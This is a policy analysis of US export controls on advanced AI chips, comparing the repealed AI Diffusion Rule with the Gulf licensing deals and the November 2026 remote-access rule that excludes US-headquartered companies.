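Humain had begun with smaller plans. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported a first order of 18,000 GB300s and a goal of 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, along with up to 500 megawatts from AMD. It also described a $5 billion agreement between Humain and Amazon's cloud business. Saudi Arabia's local companies were less established than G42, and American hyperscalers already dominated the country's data center market.

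In July 2026, BIS gave the Emirates much easier terms by moving the country into a more favorable export group. This did not open the chip trade to everyone there, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that BIS approved recipients of AI chips one by one. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, named Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies that no longer needed licenses. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised the Emirati subsidiaries of American companies to consider asking BIS to add them to the list of approved recipients. These two accounts are compatible if BIS listed some American companies at once and left the rest to apply.

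G42 and Core42 were the only Emirati companies on the list at first. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives notice otherwise, which gave BIS another chance to bargain within nine months. BIS (2026) noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers.

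### Whether American cloud companies kept their advantage

In the Emirates, American companies kept their privileged position and in some ways improved it. According to The National (2025), Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. His examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. This is much like universal status, though his list went beyond the hyperscalers to include OpenAI and xAI, which are mainly AI developers.

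The American companies also escaped the percentage limits. Under the draft agreement, they would have received 1.2 million chips over three years. Companies with universal status would have needed computing power equal to 17 million GB300s worldwide to place 1.2 million GB300s in one middle-tier country under the 7 percent limit. Measured by 8-bit speed, 17 million GB300s equal about 43 million H100s, three times what the five American hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025.

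The two policies also kept construction in the United States in different ways. A company at the 25 percent limit on chips outside the top tier had to install three chips inside the top tier for each one it added outside. Under the Emirati deal, roughly one American data center was to be built for each Emirati one, and G42 or the Emirati government would pay. The second arrangement is clearly better for a hyperscaler. It brought foreign money into the United States but allowed a much larger share of computing power to go abroad.

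Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned at the time that the deal could undermine "building the AI future in America". Other critics worried about smuggling. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that AI servers were too large to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. He was right that inspectors could count racks of servers in a known building, which is easier than tracking small orders through many distributors. But counting servers would not reveal who was renting their computing power, so the government would still have depended on the operators for that information.

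With the licenses for G42 and Humain, local companies owned some of the chips and had American companies as customers. This reversed the arrangement Harithas had expected under the AI Diffusion Rule, in which hyperscalers would own the chips and house them in leased local buildings. G42 (2025) said its license would speed up Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it was building for OpenAI with Oracle and others. In October 2026, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of Humain's 84 new megawatts would serve one unnamed American customer. American companies kept access to the computing power in these projects, but part of the profit from owning it went to Gulf states.

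The negotiated approach gave smaller American cloud companies less information about how to qualify. Under the framework, any company from a top-tier country could read the conditions for universal status and decide whether to apply. Before July 2026, a neocloud that wanted to build in Abu Dhabi had only the ordinary license process, in which the outcome could depend on talks between governments. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November approvals as a regulatory precedent, but their conditions were unpublished, which makes the precedent hard for a newcomer to follow.

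The rescission ended the hyperscalers' legal advantage outside the Gulf and the other places covered by the 2023 controls. A cloud company in Mumbai or Kuala Lumpur could buy 30,000 H100s on the same terms as Microsoft, provided it was not Chinese-owned and Nvidia was willing to sell. The hyperscalers still had more money and longer relationships with chip suppliers.

### The American AI Exports Program

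The administration also wanted to promote exports as well as permit them. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers. A package has to include chips and servers, cloud services and networks, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The government gives the packages it selects priority for its loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

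Trump ordered Commerce to invite proposals from industry-led consortia. The order set no minimum size and did not reserve places for hyperscalers, so a neocloud could supply the cloud services in a package while other companies supplied the chips and models. But the requirement to cover the whole stack suits the largest companies. Google makes its own chips, runs a cloud and develops leading models, so it could supply most of a package by itself, while a neocloud would need partners for nearly everything except the data center.

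Trump's order required the program's members to obey the export rules, so a consortium selling to Saudi Arabia still needed BIS's approval for the chips. The program therefore gave members no equivalent of universal status, although a company with the government's financial backing could reasonably expect BIS to view its license application favorably.

### The draft rule of early 2026

BIS had still not produced the replacement it had promised. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and write a more streamlined framework. Cooper had suggested several forms the replacement might take, including a worldwide license requirement without tiers, controls aimed at Southeast Asia, and direct deals between governments. The administration had started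 with the deals, and in 2026 it considered the other two.

On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that it ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version. Alper and Nellis, who described the document for Reuters on 5 March, reported that exporters would need licenses even for close allies. The conditions depended on the size of the order:

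| Chips | Reported condition | H100-equivalents if all are GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A simpler review, with a possible exemption | Up to 3,800 |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | Up to 378,000 |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export officials | Up to 757,000 |
| More than 200,000 | Security commitments and investment in the United States | More than 757,000 |

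To get the exemption for a small order, the buyer had to run software that prevented its chips from joining a larger cluster, and the exporter had to monitor the chips. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the top threshold applied to GB300s owned by one company in one country. The host government would then have to take part in the approval and make "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, though the draft gave no ratio. Alper and Nellis described the investments and the security guarantees as alternatives, while TrendForce reported that the United States would demand both.

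For a company in Malaysia, the draft was more generous than the AI Diffusion Rule. The simplest review covered more than twice as much computing power as the old small-order exception, and the draft set no fixed cap for the country. For a company in France, the draft was stricter, because the rule had let French buyers import as many chips as they wanted. None of the reported terms gave American cloud companies a general approval like universal status. If the top threshold applied to them too, Microsoft could have built a very large cluster abroad only after the host country had agreed to invest in the United States.

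Few organizations would have reached that threshold. TrendForce noted for comparison that Nscale, a British neocloud, planned to supply about 200,000 chips under one project. Because the threshold applied to each company separately, two with 150,000 chips each in the same country could apparently both have stayed below it.

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help the government stop smuggling and make the largest clusters more secure. He also thought its worldwide scope was too broad and suggested that the administration wanted leverage over its allies. Both judgments can be right, because a license requirement in Germany would show where chips went, but a demand for German investment in American data centers would not keep chips away from China.

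The White House and Commerce disagreed over the draft. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's views on export controls, and someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0". Commerce replied on social media that it would not return to the Biden approach, and said it was discussing how to formalize the one it had used in the Gulf.

BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. An official told Freifeld that it had only ever been a draft, and a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government's website gave no reason. No later proposal revived the thresholds of 1,000 and 200,000 chips.

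### The narrower plan of August 2026

By late August the administration was considering a much narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, citing The Information, reported a plan to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in nearby countries such as Thailand and Singapore. The Commerce Department might show the plan to trade groups as early as September.

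It was unclear whether the department had the authority to restrict renting itself, but it could still put conditions on the chips.

Unlike the March draft, this plan appears to have survived. On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a trip that included China, BIS issued a rule restricting the data centers that Chinese companies use abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to such companies, so BIS chose to regulate the hardware. The rule also set a separate license requirement for five countries, including Thailand and Singapore.

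## The November 2026 rule and its exclusion for US-headquartered companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, required licenses for advanced chips sent to five countries, and restricted how much computing power foreign data centers may rent to Chinese companies. Companies with a US headquarters or parent do not need these licenses. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI throughout, in line with a presidential order.

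The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release, which would make BIS at most one of its authors. As before, BIS took no comments in advance. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the Commerce Department as rushing to put the 132-page rule in place.

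In practice, the November 2026 rule tightened export controls. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license on 18 November but needed one the next day. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, called the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, but that is true only on paper because BIS had never enforced the caps that the rule repealed.

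### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, along with the three tiers and the country allocations. According to Gayed, it also deleted License Exception AIA, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS restored the older license requirements for countries under an arms embargo and the other country groups that the 2023 controls covered, so even an American company building in Saudi Arabia still needs a license.

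Universal and national status ended too. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule's other changes, which included both statuses.

It is less clear whether the October 2024 data center program still exists. Undoing only the 2025 changes would have restored it in its original form. But Gayed reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the whole "Data Center VEU" framework from the regulations. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the BIS rule that created the program, used the same name for it. If Gayed is right, data center operators can no longer get a general approval of this kind and must apply for individual licenses. His article also recommends Nvidia's shares, which is a reason for some caution, but it lists the deleted sections one by one.

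BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. The first is the manufacturing exception, which lets private companies receive controlled chips without a license in order to develop, make or store such products. This should matter in Malaysia, which has a large chip-packaging industry. The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which makes it easy for BIS to require licenses for more destinations later.

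### Licenses for five countries

The new destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up with someone the US government would have refused. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

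The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian unit. Johnson cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed helped others evade the controls, and Malaysia is investigating the local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

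The exclusion applies to chips destined for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes the qualifying company as the "ultimate consignee" or "end user", the regulations' terms for the party that finally receives or uses the goods. The only other condition in BIS's summary is that whoever ships or transfers the chips must file reports. Gayed places the exclusion in section 743.10 of the regulations and says the reports are monthly, starting on 1 December 2026.

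American companies can therefore put their own chips in a rented Malaysian building. The exclusion probably does not cover chips that a Malaysian cloud company buys to rent to OpenAI, because those chips are destined for the Malaysian company. BIS has long held that a cloud customer receives a service rather than a chip, so OpenAI could hardly count as the end user.

The wording may also let foreign groups qualify through a US subsidiary. A company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, so a subsidiary headquartered in Texas would qualify under the literal wording even if its parent were in Paris or Kuala Lumpur. BIS might disregard a subsidiary that existed only to receive chips. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent would not benefit, because BIS separately requires a license for Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

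Without the small-order exception, the requirement could also affect buyers it was never meant to target. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s without a license. The university apparently needs a license now, while an American company can send 100,000 H100s to the same city without applying for one.

BIS gave shippers a 30-day grace period for qualifying orders already on their way. It also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a worse position in the export-control system. The AI Diffusion Rule had instead offered to double a country's allocation in return for security assurances.

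Under an earlier rule, factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the evidence meets certain tests. BIS also left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a license. A start-up in Penang that designs an advanced processor for a purpose other than AI may therefore find it harder to have the chip made.

### Renting to Chinese companies

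The second license requirement depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, another embargoed country or Macau, or to a company with an ultimate parent there. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}830} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}$$

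This is a small amount by the standards of AI developers. Only about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s reach it, and Nvidia sells those in racks of 72, so three full racks exceed the limit. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{758 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or more than a year to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Harithas attributed to GPT-4's training. A Chinese company can still fine-tune models or serve a modest number of users without its provider needing a license, but it could not train a competitive large model on that much computing power.

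The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three sites is over the limit if the sites are linked, because the total is 900, but not if they operate separately. Hyperscalers deliberately connect their data centers this way, so they will probably have to count more of their sites together than a small provider would.

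It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers together. Its explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" headquartered in China in one place and to "companies" in another. Suppose a provider has ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each. It is far below the threshold if BIS counts each customer separately and well above it if BIS counts them together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the threshold and aggregation work.

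The requirement also covers later changes in how chips are used. If a data center imports chips for a Japanese customer and then rents them to a Chinese one, the owner or operator may need a license for the change, even if another company originally imported the chips. A company also cannot avoid the control by building a US-origin chip into a foreign-made server. Many US export rules exempt foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American content, but BIS did not allow that exemption for this control.

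*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has materially narrowed, but not entirely reversed, its old position on cloud computing. BIS still regulates the movement and use of the hardware rather than the rental itself. Chips installed in Virginia are never exported, so the new control does not seem to stop their owner from renting them to a Chinese company. BIS's summary refers to "overseas" data centers.

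BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The obvious beneficiary is ByteDance, which runs both TikTok's recommendations and large language models. Harithas expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. If filled with H100s, that capacity would exceed the threshold nearly 600 times over, so ByteDance's access will depend on how much of the work counts as recommendation. The same chips can run recommender systems and language models, and a landlord or cloud company may struggle to tell which a customer is running.

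Operators whose data centers already provided more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS will decide these applications case by case. The nominal time limit for a license decision is also 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

BIS says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", meaning it could lose access to new chips but would not be penalized directly for continuing the service. BIS may have chosen this approach because the operator imported its chips lawfully and has not shipped anything since. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments significant but contestable. The threat should still be enough to make most operators comply, since a data center company that cannot buy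 new chips will soon lose its customers.

### The exclusion compared with universal status

The exclusion for American companies covers only the license requirement for the five countries. Microsoft, like any other company, needs a license to rent a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance. It could have rented ByteDance the same cluster under universal status to run finished models or train smaller ones. The new rule is therefore stricter toward the hyperscalers on Chinese customers than the old one would have been, but more generous on almost everything else.

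| | Universal status | US-headquartered exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | Chip owners from the United States and 18 partners | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent |
| Where it applies | All countries outside the bottom tier | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Application | Required, with a decision in about 30 days | None |
| Notice before using a new site | 180 days | None reported |
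| Security conditions | FedRAMP High controls, building standards and staff vetting | None reported |
| Limits on volume | 7, 25 and 50 percent of the company's own total | None |
| Reports | Twice a year, by the holder | Monthly, by the supplier |
| Companies from allied countries | Eligible if from one of the 18 partners | License required |

The largest difference is in security, because neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions a security condition for the exclusion. By these accounts, an American company qualifies even with poor security, while a Japanese company has to apply however good its security is.

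A US headquarters has some value as a security test because US prosecutors can easily reach the company's managers and assets. The monthly reports should also help BIS notice unusual orders. But the argument for trusting hyperscalers was that they have too much business to lose by smuggling, which is not true of every American company. A new California trading company with a handful of employees has the same exclusion as Google. It would still break the law if it passed the chips to China, but BIS would not have examined it first.

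The end of the percentage limits matters most to Oracle, whose plans for Malaysia would probably have exceeded them. The exclusion lets the company build there without keeping a set share of its computing power domestically. BIS has dropped the main measure that would have kept American companies' chips in the United States.

### One Malaysian project under both rules

Suppose four cloud companies each want to install 20,000 H100-equivalents in the Malaysian state of Johor. Each installation would total about 317 million TPP, or 40 percent of the country allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. Including the new chips, a hyperscaler would own 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and an American neocloud and a French company would own 100,000 each. The fourth company, which is Malaysian, would own only the new chips.

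| Company | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler | Universal status, with room for up to 140,000 | No license |
| US neocloud | Ordinary license or national status, since universal status allows only 7,000 | No license |
| French cloud company | The same options as the neocloud | License |
| Malaysian cloud company | Ordinary license or national status | License |

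The hyperscaler no longer has to apply or pay to bring the site up to the FedRAMP High standard. The neocloud gains more, because it can now build as freely as the hyperscaler. To place 20,000 chips in Malaysia under universal status, it would have needed about 286,000 worldwide, nearly three times what it had. Its realistic choices were a license that might depend on the allocation or an approval process with no deadline.

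The French company no longer has equal standing with the neocloud. If its parent had been in Poland, it would have been outside the top tier in 2025 and would have lost less. The company needs a license for a site in Malaysia but not for one in India. India is not among the five countries, and exports there generally required no license under the 2023 controls.

Under the November 2026 rule, the Malaysian company no longer competes for a fixed allocation, and BIS could in principle license far more than 20,000 chips. But BIS's summary gives no standard for reviewing these applications, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule presumed approval until the allocation was full. The company also cannot start with 1,700 chips under the small-order exception while it waits for a license. A bank might reasonably prefer the AI Diffusion Rule, because anyone could have looked up how much of the allocation remained.

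Either foreign company could avoid the license by renting from an American provider in Johor. Harithas had predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would have the same effect. The new rule also gives Malaysian landlords a reason to prefer American tenants, although that reason now applies to neoclouds as much as to hyperscalers.

All four companies would need a license if they planned to rent, say, 1,000 of the H100s to ByteDance for a chatbot.

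### Nationality and size

The new rule gives preference based on nationality. A company's allowance no longer grows with its stock of chips, and the company doesn't have to spread the cost of certification over many sites or have experience as a federal contractor. These changes address most of the Semiconductor Industry Association's concerns about universal status harming smaller American cloud companies.

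The largest companies will probably still use the exclusion the most, because they have the money to build abroad. Google has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But the largest companies' advantage over CoreWeave now comes mostly from capital and existing customers rather than from the regulation.

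Foreign competitors have a stronger complaint than they had in 2025. They could apply for universal or national status under the AI Diffusion Rule, but they cannot use the November 2026 rule's exclusion. Gayed, who supports the November 2026 rule, writes that it "explicitly favors U.S.-headquartered companies over foreign competitors". But it favors them in only five countries. A French or Malaysian company can compete with Microsoft on equal legal terms in India, which the AI Diffusion Rule would not have allowed.

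The value of the preference will depend on how BIS handles license applications, and BIS has not yet had time to establish a record. If it approves most applications within a few weeks, a foreign company will lose little more than time and some legal fees. If applications take many months or depend on negotiations between governments, as they did for G42, customers in Southeast Asia will have good reason to choose an American provider.

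### Reactions

Singapore's government responded first and most carefully. Its ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). A government spokesperson defended the country's reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and promised firm action against any that used the country to evade the controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

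Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, also asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses in return (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). By 18 November, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Such an arrangement could restore some of what national status had offered, but the governments have not announced any terms.

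Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply. He said in interviews that the rule would give investors "clear direction", but also that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. He planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects, and expected companies with non-American customers to face more checks. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reported calls for better guidance.

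By 1 December Johari was more openly frustrated. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request was fair because US law had not required licenses for most of these shipments and Malaysia had no proper records. The monthly reports and new license applications should give Washington a list of future importers, but they will reveal little about chips that arrived earlier.

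On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, he said the American condition was that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule contains no such requirement, so he may have been referring to wider trade talks. He distinguished between American and other companies much as the exclusion does, but for the opposite purpose, to keep Malaysia open to Chinese investment.

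Investors expected Malaysian companies to suffer. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reported that shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November. A single day's low is a better measure of investors' surprise than of the eventual damage, particularly as American companies can keep building in Malaysia.

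Public responses from Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are harder to find. The positions of the large American cloud companies are not yet clear. These companies gain from the exclusion but could lose Chinese customers abroad, so they have reasons both to welcome the rule and to ask for changes.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as a sign that the United States was serious about closing loopholes. His statement, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), concerned Chinese access and did not mention the preference for American companies.

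BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It will then have 29 days to change the threshold or clarify how to count linked data centers before existing providers need licenses.
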